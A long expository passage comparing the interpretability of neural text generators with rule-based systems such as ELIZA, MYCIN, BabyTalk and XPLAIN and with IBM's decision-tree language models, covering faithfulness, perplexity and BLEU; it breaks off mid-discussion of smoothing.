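# The interpretability cost of neural text generators compared with rule-based and decision-tree systems

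## What it means to explain a machine-written text

A text generator is a program that produces sentences. Some generators start from data. A weather service's program, for example, turns a table of forecast values into a few lines of prose. Others start from a prompt, such as a question typed to a chatbot, or continue existing text. Text generators have existed since the 1960s. The early ones used written rules and fill-in templates, while most current ones use neural networks, which learn from large collections of text and store what they learn as millions or billions of numbers.

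Generating text that states or summarises structured data is called data-to-text. The data often come as triples of a subject, a predicate and an object, as they do in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025). *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) gives an example in which the facts (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810) become the sentence "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland". The example is short enough to follow through any kind of generator while asking why "1810" appears.

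Many generators contain a language model, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines as a model that gives a probability to each possible next word. In practice the model predicts tokens, which may be words or parts of words, so "1810" can be one token or several. After "Chopin was born in", a language model will spread its probability over "1810", "Poland", "Warsaw", "a" and thousands of less likely tokens. The program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. An n-gram model gets the probabilities by counting short word sequences in a body of text, while a neural language model computes them from learned numbers called weights.

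### The claim

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes how language systems traditionally used "inherently explainable" techniques, such as rules, decision trees (chains of yes/no questions) and simple statistical models. Deep learning made the systems much better in many cases, but "at the expense of models becoming less interpretable". Systems whose steps a person can read and follow are usually called white boxes, and the others black boxes.

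The claim that rule-based and decision-tree systems were transparent is separate from the claim that the gain in text quality required a loss of transparency. The second claim could be false even if the first is true.

The survey states both claims as background and tests neither. Its team at IBM Research searched the titles of papers from four major conferences between 2013 and 2019 for words like "explainability", found 107, and kept 50. The most common topics were question answering, social media and syntax analysis, so text generation was not the main focus. The survey also doesn't compare rule-based generators with neural ones. Danilevsky and colleagues are more careful in the closing pages than in the opening. They note that some researchers report that explainability reduces predictive quality while others report the opposite, and they doubt that anyone can settle the matter before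 the field agrees on how to measure an explanation. Of the 50 papers they kept, 32 evaluated their explanations informally or not at all.

More recent work tends to accept that interpretable models were once less capable, but not that they must be. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, agree that models with built-in transparency used to lack the expressive power for complex language tasks, but argue that newer designs avoid this trade-off. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, go further and set out to refute the idea that interpretability reduces capability. They have a stake in the answer, since their team at Guide Labs built a model on the opposite assumption.

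### Three questions about one word

Someone who asks why "1810" appears may want to know any of these:

- What in the input led to it?
- Which step of the system chose it?
- Which source or training text did it come from?

For a template program, the answers are closely linked. The birth-year triple supplied the number, a line of code with a slot for the year put it in the sentence, and whoever filled in the database is the source. Nobody needs to separate the questions, which may be part of why the old systems have such a good reputation.

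A neural generator can state a correct fact without taking it from the input. Suppose someone edits the input triple so that Chopin's birth year is 1825. If the generator now writes "1825", it was using the input. If it still writes "1810", the year came from training text, where Chopin's real dates must occur many times. The original sentence is correct and looks the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from reading it where the year came from.

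Results from Lango and Dušek offer weak evidence that facts a language model has learned can override its input. They ran generators on true facts and on counterfactual ones, made by switching the names of the entities. The language model Llama 3.3 added unsupported statements to 2.7% of its outputs on the true facts and 20.9% on the counterfactual ones, while a rule-based program did so in 3.4% and 6.9%. Learned facts overriding the input would explain the language model's larger increase. But Llama 3.3 also judged the outputs, and it may have marked some statements as unsupported because it had learned that they were false.

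Madsen and colleagues ask three similar questions, but their second is which human-recognisable topics inside the model drove the output, whereas an engineer asks for the step. Their method also retrieves training passages that the model represents in a similar way to its output, though they say plainly that this similarity does not show that a passage influenced the output. A biography of Chopin might closely resemble the sentence and have had no effect on it. Showing an effect would require estimating what the model would have written if it had never trained on that biography.

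### One output, or the whole system

An explanation is local if it accounts for one output, such as why "1810" appears in this sentence, and global if it accounts for how the generator handles any set of facts. Of the 50 papers Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed, 46 gave local explanations and four gave global ones. They also distinguish explanations that a model produces while making its prediction from post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces afterwards. They give decision trees and rules as examples of globally self-explaining models.

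Whether a person can understand such a model depends on its size. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. It calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree that tests whether blood pressure exceeds 150 has such an explanation.

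Choosing a particular type of model guarantees neither property. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that simulatability has two readings: a person can trace a single answer through the model, or can survey the whole model. The time it takes to follow one path through a tree grows much more slowly than the tree, so a person may be able to do the first but not the second. Researchers who want the stronger property have to limit the model's size, which is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees.

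The rule-based generator of Warczyński and colleagues is much easier to explain under one reading than the other. A typical rule is five lines of code, and an experienced programmer who was given five faulty outputs took an average of three minutes to fix each one, so the system is a white box when the question is about a single sentence. But it has more than 110,000 rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind, so it is less transparent when the question is how it will handle unfamiliar data.

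Decomposable models can also mislead. In a simple statistical model that weighs words one by one, anyone can read off each word's coefficient. But Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability in Practice* that when several words tend to occur together and jointly predict an outcome, each may get a smaller coefficient than a less important word does. A reader who sees every coefficient can therefore still misjudge which words matter most.

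### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations most often go wrong by being convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, "I wrote 1810 because the birth-year field contains 1810" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the generator would have written "1810" whatever the field contained. In their own example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since it carries legal weight.

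People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users does not test faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

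So the test has to be an intervention: change something and see what happens. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions.

Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of the change. Their formal version uses the logit, the raw score a neural model gives a candidate token before the scores become probabilities. Let $\Delta \ell$ be the change in the logit of "1810" when someone removes the birth-year triple, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ the change that the explanation implies. Agreement requires

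$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. If an explanation credits the triple with six points of the logit, and removing the triple lowers the logit by one, the explanation has failed for any tolerance below five.

Validity means that the model was trained to handle the change made to its input. Suppose the tester blanks out "1810" with a symbol that never occurred in training. The output may change a great deal, but this could just reflect how the model reacts to strange input, and so be weak evidence about the role of the year. This condition happens to suit the Guide Labs model, which was trained on texts with blanked-out tokens, but the concern is still sound and applies to any method that deletes or replaces words.

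A rule-based program allows a cruder version of the agreement test. Lango and Dušek highlighted a random word in a generated text and asked two software engineers for the line of code that produced it. An answer counted as correct if deleting that line made the word disappear. Both engineers were correct in every case. The criterion is somewhat lenient, because deleting a line that only reads the birth year from the data would also remove "1810" from the text, but it checks the explanation against the program's behaviour without relying on anyone's sense of what sounds right.

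Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim, and that such methods should have to pass the same tests as any other. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch, and a single counterexample should not rule out a method. Evaluations should instead establish how faithful the method is, for which models and on which inputs. The tolerance $\xi$ is one way to quantify this.

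### Measuring quality

To say that quality had a price, one also needs a measure of quality. Two automatic ones turn up constantly.

Perplexity is, according to Jurafsky and Martin, the standard measure of a language model considered apart from any application. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

where $p_1$ is the probability the model gave the first token, $p_2$ the probability it gave the second in view of the first, and so on. The result is a geometric average of the inverse probabilities. Lower is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, and the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

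Perplexity does not account for meaning. As *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) warns, a sentence can be fluent and still wrong, and "Chopin was born in 1811 in Poland" will probably score about as well as the correct statement. Perplexity is also an unreliable measure of fluency. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text made of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence with an unusual use of the word "carrot" had the highest.

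Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a sharper result for a wide class of transformers, the network design behind most current language models. If such a model can copy one kind of long string of bits confidently and correctly, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost equally good perplexity. Intuitively, this happens because perplexity averages over all tokens. If a model copies a thousand zeros perfectly and then gets the final bit wrong, that error has little effect on the average. Similarly, "1810" is only a small part of the sentence, but it is the part that has to be right.

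Perplexity is also hard to compare across kinds of generator, because a template program gives no probabilities and so has no perplexity of its own. Researchers can score its sentences with an outside language model, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) scores both human and machine texts with Llama 3, but the score then reflects how predictable the sentences are to that model.

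BLEU works on any text, whatever produced it. It counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences, usually up to four words long, also appear in human-written reference texts, and it penalises outputs that are too short. If the reference is "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland", the same sentence with the false date "1811" matches it on six of seven words and four of six word pairs. The true sentence "Born in 1810, Chopin came from Poland" matches on only five words and two pairs, so it scores lower.

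In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) examined 284 correlations, reported in 34 papers, between BLEU and human or practical measures of quality. The correlations supported using BLEU to diagnose machine translation systems, its original purpose, but not to evaluate other kinds of systems or individual texts, which rules out most of its uses in data-to-text research. In Lango and Dušek's tests on a set of facts taken from dialogues, BART, a small neural model trained on the matching human sentences, had a BLEU score of 0.94, against 0.20 for Llama 3.3. Yet the automatic judge rated 50% of BART's sentences grammatical and 98% of Llama's. The judge was also Llama 3.3 and may have been biased toward its own style, but a gap that wide suggests that BART scored high on BLEU mostly because it had learned the phrasing of the references.

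## How rule-based generators work and why their output can be traced

A rule-based generator follows written instructions about what to put in a text and how to word it. One of the earliest, ELIZA, held typed conversations with people at MIT in the 1960s. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence, and each keyword came with rules for taking the sentence apart and building a reply from the pieces. Weizenbaum (1966) gives the example of a user who types "It seems that you hate me". One rule matches any sentence with "you" followed later by "me", and picks out the words between them. Another rule inserts those words into a stock reply, giving "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules would work on any verb, whatever it meant. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or went back to something from earlier in the conversation.

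Weizenbaum published the rules partly to dispel the impression that his program was intelligent. Once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and what remains is "a mere collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding the program as intelligent. His remark also fairly describes a complete explanation, because a person with the script and enough patience could have produced every reply by hand.

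### The five stages

ELIZA mostly rearranged the user's own words. A program that summarises data also has to select its material, and the larger ones usually split the job into stages that run in order. *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems* (Reiter, 2007) proposed the most common division. *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2024) illustrates it with a simplified program that gives drivers feedback on their speed. Its input is a table of GPS readings from a short trip along two streets, both with a 30 mph limit.

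| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Signal analysis | 21 speed readings, one per second | Two stretches of speeding on King Street and one on St Machar Drive |
| Data interpretation | The three stretches | A cluster of two incidents on King Street, and the single incident on St Machar Drive |
| Document planning | The cluster and the single incident | A plan for one sentence, about King Street only |
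| Microplanning | The sentence plan | Subject "you", verb "speed" in the past tense, modifier "twice", location "on King Street" |
| Surface realisation | Those grammatical choices | "You sped twice on King Street." |

Signal analysis removes noise and looks for patterns. The car's GPS readings on King Street were over the limit from 9:00:01 to 9:00:05, except for a reading of exactly 30 at 9:00:03. GPS is inexact, so the program treats that reading as noise and records one stretch of speeding instead of two.

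Data interpretation turns patterns into facts that a reader might care about. It can group incidents, grade them (20 mph over the limit might count as very dangerous) or identify one event as the cause of another. Reiter notes that developers often spend more time on this stage than on any other.

Document planning selects which of these facts go into the text and sets their order. It usually follows a simple script, such as "keep everything above a certain importance and put it in order of time". This stage leaves out St Machar Drive because the speeding there was briefer and slower.

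During microplanning, the program chooses its words. It could have written "on two occasions" instead of "twice", for example. It also chooses how to refer to things. "King Street" is enough for a reader who knows that the trip was in Aberdeen, but other readers may need "King Street, Aberdeen". The program also decides which facts to merge into one sentence. Merging saves words but can mislead. If the program uses "and" to join the fact that a nurse gave a baby morphine with the fact that the baby vomited, readers may infer that the morphine caused the vomiting.

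Surface realisation handles grammar and punctuation, such as forming "sped" from "speed", capitalising the first word and ending the sentence with a full stop. Developers often leave this to an existing software library.

Because the stages are separate, a developer can trace a single word back to the data. Microplanning chose "twice" to express a count of two. That count came from the cluster, which held two incidents because signal analysis had ignored the reading at 9:00:03. If the program had accepted that reading, the sentence would have been "You sped three times on King Street". A driver who had in fact slowed down for a second could identify which decision was wrong.

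### A trace for "1810"

The facts about Chopin are already in symbolic form, so there is no signal to analyse and little to interpret. A few rules are enough to plan the sentence and word it:

```
PLANNING RULES (try in this order; use the first that matches)

  year-and-place:
    IF the facts include (X, birth year, Y) and (X, birthplace, P)
    THEN plan BORN(person X, year Y, place P)

  place-only:
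    IF the facts include (X, birthplace, P)
    THEN plan BORN(person X, place P)

WORDING RULES

  word-year-and-place:
    BORN(person X, year Y, place P)  ->  "[X] was born in [Y] in [P]."

  word-place-only:
    BORN(person X, place P)  ->  "[X] was born in [P]."
```

Given (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), the program prints "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." If it also logs each step, the log for "1810" looks like this:

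```
"1810"
  template slot:   [Y] in word-year-and-place
  sentence plan:   BORN(Chopin, 1810, Poland)
  planning rule:   year-and-place
  input fact:      (Chopin, birth year, 1810)
```

Anyone can check this explanation by changing a fact, rule or template. The program gets the year only from the stored fact, so changing that fact to 1825 changes the sentence to "Chopin was born in 1825 in Poland." Deleting the rule year-and-place makes place-only the first match, and the output becomes "Chopin was born in Poland." If word-year-and-place is deleted instead, the program has a plan but no way to word it, so it prints nothing. Changing that template to, say, "[X] came from [P] and was born in [Y]." rewords the sentence for every person whose year and place of birth are both in the database.

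The order of the rules matters too. Chopin's facts satisfy the conditions of both planning rules, and the year appears in the sentence only because year-and-place comes first. If a programmer swapped the two rules, "1810" would disappear even though neither rule had changed. The log records which rule fired, but to understand why place-only did not fire, a reader has to know how the program chooses between them.

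### When the rules run out

These rules fail easily in cases their author did not anticipate. If the database has a person's birth year but no birthplace, no planning rule matches and the program prints nothing, although it could have stated the year. If the database contains (Chopin, instrument, piano), the program leaves that fact out, and a reader can't tell that it is missing. If someone entered "unknown" as Homer's birth year, the program prints "Homer was born in unknown in Greece."

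Each of these failures is easy to diagnose, and the repair is usually a new rule or an extra condition, but somebody first has to think of the case or come across it. A template in the preprint of Reiter's book shows how easily a case can be missed. It reports basketball scores, using "destroyed", "defeated" or "edged" depending on the margin. As printed, it describes a tied match as one team having "edged" the other, because the condition for a narrow win also accepts a margin of zero. Because of a mistake in another line, when the second team wins by between 5 and 19 points, the output describes that team as defeating itself. Anyone who reads the lines closely can see both mistakes. But Reiter is one of the most experienced people in the field and the template has only seven branches, so larger rule sets may well contain similar errors even though people can read them.

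Rules can also interact in more ways in larger systems. Reiter's 2022 blog post *What are the Problems with Rule-Based NLG?* describes the main difficulty as making many separate facts read as one coherent story. A match report might mention players, teams, winning streaks and the league, and developers have to write rules that fit together whichever facts come up, so the number of combinations grows very quickly. Maintenance is hard for a similar reason, because it can be difficult to work out which rule to change, and the change may unexpectedly break another. A developer may therefore be able to trace any sentence the system has produced but not predict how an edit will affect the others.

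### Forecasts and intensive care

FoG, an early commercial system, wrote weather forecasts for Environment Canada. It entered regular use in 1991–92, and by 1994 it was producing 40% of the country's operational marine forecasts, according to Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues (1994). They describe a system that selected the content, planned the text in a language-neutral form, and then produced both English and French from that plan. This makes mistakes easier to trace, because a mistake in both versions most likely arose before the languages split, while one in the French alone points to the French rules. Arria's *FoG*, a first-hand history of the system, adds that forecasters could edit the picture of the weather that served as its input. They could therefore correct a forecast at its source instead of rewriting the sentences. FoG went out of use in 1995.

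SumTime, a later forecasting project at the University of Aberdeen, shows how being able to read a system helps its developers improve it. Forecasters disagreed about the phrase "by evening". One had used it to mean midnight in 80 of 91 cases, while another had used it to mean 6 pm in 30 of 47. The developers trained a readable model to choose time phrases, and one of its inputs was who had written each forecast. By inspecting the model, they saw which phrases depended on the writer, and with an expert's help they changed it so that it never chose those phrases. It could still use "by midnight", which everyone understood the same way.

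A trace of a single forecast would probably not have exposed this problem. It would have shown a rule turning 00:00 into "by evening", which would have looked right to a forecaster who used the phrase that way.

Reiter describes BabyTalk, a family of programs for a neonatal intensive care unit, as one of the most sophisticated rule-based systems ever built. One version summarised recent events for doctors and nurses who had to decide on treatment, another wrote handover reports for nurses, and a third wrote daily updates for parents. A slide in Gatt, *Microplanning*, gives a typical sentence: "There were 3 successive bradycardias down to 69." (Bradycardias are episodes of slow heart rate.)

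Tracing a BabyTalk sentence back to the data takes more work than tracing "1810". When a baby kicked or a nurse picked it up, the sensors could lose contact with the skin and record a heart rate of zero, so the program had to filter out these readings. The recorded times of procedures could also be wrong, because nurses often entered them afterward, sometimes from memory. BabyTalk tried to correct these times by looking for the procedure's expected effect on the sensor readings. A time in the finished text might therefore differ from the one in the hospital's records, though it could still be traced to the rule that inferred it.

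An early version of the program also produced bad text from rules that were working as intended. It prioritized sudden changes, which matter more to clinicians than slow ones. One summary reported that a baby's blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and, a sentence later, that it "suddenly decreased to 9.3". Readers complained that this made no sense. The level had risen to 19 in between, but slowly, so the planning rule had left the rise out. The developers fixed the text by mentioning the rise, even though it was clinically unimportant.

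Problems like this one seem to have mattered in practice. Portet, Gatt and colleagues (2009) report a clinical experiment in which people made better decisions with human-written summaries than with graphs, but did only about as well with BabyTalk's summaries as with graphs. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) attribute many of the texts' problems to weak narrative. No single rule determines whether a text forms a coherent story, so tracing one word or sentence does little to help find that kind of fault.

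### Questions MYCIN could answer

A trace is more useful if people who do not read code can question it. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on identifying and treating infections, could explain its advice in English. It stored its knowledge as if–then rules, each with a number indicating how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints the question's purpose, to determine the category of the organism, and lists the facts already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result from a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule being tested. Given those facts, an infection from outside the hospital would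 be strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the next goal, identifying the organism itself, and the rule that connects the two goals.

HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program displays the rule it used. When the doctor asks the same about the staining result, the program displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered earlier.

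To make this possible, MYCIN recorded each consultation as a tree. Each goal's entry showed which rules the program had tried, whether each one succeeded, and which condition had failed if it did not. The WHY command moved up the tree, and the HOW command moved down. MYCIN could also use the record to explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding what had blocked the rules that would have led there.

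MYCIN generated its English explanations from the rules themselves. Programmers built every rule out of about 60 basic functions, each with a template for putting it into words, so nobody had to write an explanation for a new rule or revise one when a rule changed. This is good evidence that the explanations were faithful, because the rule on the doctor's screen was the rule that had run. However, the explanation routines did not read the code that decided which rule to try next. Programmers had built their own understanding of that code into the routines, so the explanations could have been wrong if someone had changed how MYCIN chose its rules without updating the routines.

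### Reasons that the rules leave out

When William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, tried to use its rules to teach medical students, he found that its explanations lacked the reasons behind the rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he recalls writing an essay in 1975 called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule is short and clear, but it leaves out the reason for it, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could report that it had applied the rule, but it could not justify the rule to a student, because the program did not contain the justification.

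Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, shows that a rule's wording could also mislead. One of MYCIN's rules for meningitis requires that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. A student would naturally read both conditions as evidence about which bacteria are involved, because nothing in the rule distinguishes medical conditions from practical ones. The age condition is a practical one. The rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so checking the age first saves the program from asking about a child's drinking.

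Clancey found even less rationale for the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when it was entered. If a student asked why MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that the alcoholism rule had a lower number. That answer is faithful and complete, but it doesn't help the student learn to diagnose meningitis.

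The experts could not easily have written down the reasons for their rules. Clancey reports that doctors often could not say why the rules they believed and followed were correct. An explanation also has no natural stopping point. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding, and how much of it is worth giving depends on what the listener already knows. When Clancey's team reorganised MYCIN's rules to make their purposes explicit, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for.

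The missing reasons matter most when someone needs to break a rule. A doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule protects a child's teeth from staining can see that a life-threatening infection might justify the drug anyway, but someone who has only the rule cannot tell how much harm an exception would do.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes an attempt to solve this problem by recording the reasons for a program's steps while the program was being built. Swartout had worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The old version could translate its own code into English. For high calcium in the blood, the translation showed that the program set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75", but not why calcium should affect the dose. Swartout compared such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the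 baking powder is for. The program's traces also included many bookkeeping steps, such as moving a condition from one list to another, which Swartout thought more likely to confuse doctors than to help them.

Swartout gave XPLAIN a model of the medical facts and general principles for treatment, rather than finished rules. One fact was that low potassium and high digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely. One principle was that if a finding in a patient adds to a drug's dangerous effects, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN searched the facts for every finding that fit the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote code to check for each. It also recorded which fact and principle had produced each piece of code. When a doctor asked why the new program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could print the chain of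 causes from low potassium to a dangerous heart rhythm and explain that the program would reduce the dose for that reason.

Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the principle that XPLAIN used for such conditions, so the developers went back to the medical literature and learned that the disease slows how fast the kidneys remove the drug, which calls for a different calculation. The old program could list the steps it followed for myxedema, but nothing in that list indicated that they were wrong.

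XPLAIN rebuilt only major portions of the digitalis program, and someone had to supply the facts and principles by hand. It also couldn't explain some of the conditions Swartout had attached to its principles, such as why two risk factors had to add to each other's effects. More fundamentally, its justifications could be no more accurate than its medical facts. If the model had contained a false claim about calcium, XPLAIN would have written code based on that claim and then used the same claim to justify the code.

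Clancey writes in his 1993 notes that the MYCIN team in the 1970s thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He had since come to see such explanations as accounts of why people wrote the rule, which help others interpret and improve it but do not prove it right. The trace for "1810" has the same limit. It shows which fact, rule and template put the year in the sentence, and anyone can confirm this by changing them. But it does not show whether the database is correct, so a person who doubts that Chopin was born in 1810 needs other evidence.

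## Decision trees and word counts as text generators

MYCIN's rules came from doctors, but a computer can also derive rules from text. In 1987 Bahl, Brown and colleagues at IBM filed a patent application, *Design and construction of a binary-tree system for language modelling*, for a process that they wrote resembles an expert system but "in fact has no expert". Their program learns a series of yes/no questions and uses the answers to predict the next word.

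They designed it mainly for speech recognition, where a language model helps a program choose between words that sound alike. The same model can generate text one word at a time.

The obvious rival was the trigram model, an n-gram model that predicts each word from the two before it. In its simplest form, it gets the probability of "1810" after "born in" by counting:

$$P(\text{1810} \mid \text{born in}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{born in 1810})}{\text{count}(\text{born in})}$$

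A trigram model predicts a word from the fraction of times it followed the previous two words in the training text. That fraction fully explains the prediction, and anyone with the text can check it. In "Chopin was born in", the name is too far back to affect the prediction, so the model gives "1810" the same probability for Chopin as for Bach. Rosenfeld (1996) points out in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* that a trigram model also treats "gold prices fell to" and "gold prices fell yesterday to" as very different contexts, although they should lead to similar predictions. Rosenfeld also describes an experiment at IBM in which people guessed the next word of a document after reading everything before it. In 40% of the cases where they beat a trigram model, the word or a related one had already appeared in the document.

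### How a tree predicts a word

A decision tree can use words from further back without a separate count for every long sequence. Each question in the IBM method has the form "is the word in position $i$ a member of the set $S$?", where $S$ is a list of words. The answers lead down the tree to a leaf, which holds a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The tree in *A tree-based statistical language model for natural language speech recognition* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1989) used the preceding 20 words and a 5,000-word vocabulary.

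The program chooses its questions by how much they reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of training examples at that point in the tree whose next word is $w$. The entropy is 0 if the next word is always the same and 2 if it is one of four equally common words.

Suppose 16 contexts in the training text end with "in", and the program compares two questions. Question A is whether the word before "in" belongs to the set {born, baptised}. Question B is whether the word two places before "in" is "was". The counts below are invented.

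| Contexts | Next word "1810" | Next word "Poland" | Next word "the" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.50 |
| A: yes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A: no | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.00 |
| B: yes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| B: no | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.81 |

Before any question, the entropy is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. Question A divides the contexts into two groups of eight with an average entropy of 0.5 bits, a reduction of 1 bit. Question B leaves an average of about 1.16 bits, a reduction of 0.34, so the program picks question A. Realistic reductions are much smaller. In the patent's example, the best of five questions is whether a particular earlier word is "not", "none", "never" or "no", which reduces the entropy by 0.13 bits.

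The program also has to find the sets. A vocabulary of 5,000 words has $2^{5000}$ possible sets for each position, too many to try, so the program starts with an empty set and adds whichever word lowers the entropy most. It then checks whether removing a word would lower the entropy further, and repeats both steps until no change helps. It does this for every position and keeps the best question overall.

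Lower entropy on the training text is weak evidence that a question is useful, because even an arbitrary split almost always reduces it (Filimonov, 2011, *Decision Tree-Based Syntactic Language Modeling*). Bahl and colleagues therefore set aside about half of their data and kept a question only if it also reduced the entropy on that half.

Now suppose the program divides the eight "born" and "baptised" contexts again, by whether the word four places back is "Chopin" or "Schumann". Four contexts pass this test, and "1810" comes next in three of them. Read aloud, the path to this leaf is:

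> The last word is "in". The word before it is "born" or "baptised". Two words before that is "Chopin" or "Schumann". In three of the four training passages that fit this description, the next word was "1810".

The explanation is faithful, because changing "Chopin" to "Bach" sends the context down another branch and changes the probabilities in a way that anyone can work out in advance. It leaves out why Chopin and Schumann belong together. Both were born in 1810, so the set helps to predict the year, but the tree stores only the set. As with the tetracycline rule, someone can follow it without knowing the reason for it.

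The path also shows that the year did not come from a database, because the tree's only inputs are the preceding words.

Bahl and colleagues reported that their 1989 tree was better than an equivalent trigram model. According to Rosenfeld's *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (2000), the tree reduced perplexity by 4%, and by a further 9% when the researchers mixed its probabilities with the trigram model's. The tree took many months to train. By Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, a 5% reduction usually makes no practical difference, while 10% to 20% is noteworthy. By that standard, the tree gave a noteworthy improvement only as part of the mixture, which is harder to explain than either model alone.

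### How the trees became unreadable

The path above is easier to read than a path through a real language-model tree. Researchers made several changes to improve the trees' predictions, some of them in the first such tree, and each change made the explanations longer or harder to understand.

One change was to put several conditions into a single node. To check whether two conditions both hold, a simple tree tests the first and then, on the "yes" branch, the second. Contexts that fail end up in two separate places, with fewer examples in each. Bahl and colleagues avoided this with a structure they called a pylon, which starts with one condition and keeps attaching another with "and" or "or", as in "((A and B) or C) and D". In *Incorporating POS Tagging into Language Modeling*, Heeman and Allen found that pylons lowered their tree's perplexity from 25.36 to 24.17, or by 4.7%, on 58,000 words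 of transcribed conversation. A person can still work out which way a context goes at such a node, but the contexts that go the same way may have little in common, since some pass because of A and B and others only because of C.

Another change was to use word classes that a program had formed in advance. In *Class-based n-gram models of natural language*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues assigned words to classes according to how often they occurred with other words. Heeman and Allen used a similar method to arrange words in a branching hierarchy, and gave each word a string of bits recording its place. Their decision tree could then ask whether the third bit of a word's string was one, a question that a reader cannot interpret without the hierarchy.

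The classes often look sensible. Heeman and Allen's program separated "I", "we" and "they" from "me", "us" and "them" without being instructed to. Corduneanu's *A Pylonic Decision-Tree Language Model with Optimal Question Selection* lists a class containing "farmer", "teacher", "driver" and "trader". But another class contains "plummeted", "plunged", "soared" and "surged". Grouping these words probably helps predict what follows, since any of them might precede "to" or "by", but someone who knows only that a word is in this class cannot tell whether prices went up or down.

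Rosenfeld's 2000 survey reports that a second major attempt at decision-tree language models, which tested only the codes of automatically formed word classes, also gave disappointing results, and that researchers largely abandoned the approach. Automatic classes were more successful in n-gram models, where they sometimes cut perplexity by about 10%, but only when combined with a model based on individual words.

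Smoothing complicates even a simple path. The leaf in the invented example rests on four passages, so its estimate of 75% for "1810" is unreliable, and it gives a probability of zero to every word that did not occur in those passages. Bahl and colleagues corrected for this by mixing each node's distribution with that of the node above:

$$Q_n(w) = \lambda_n P_n(w) + (1-\lambda_n)\,Q_{\text{parent}}(w)$$

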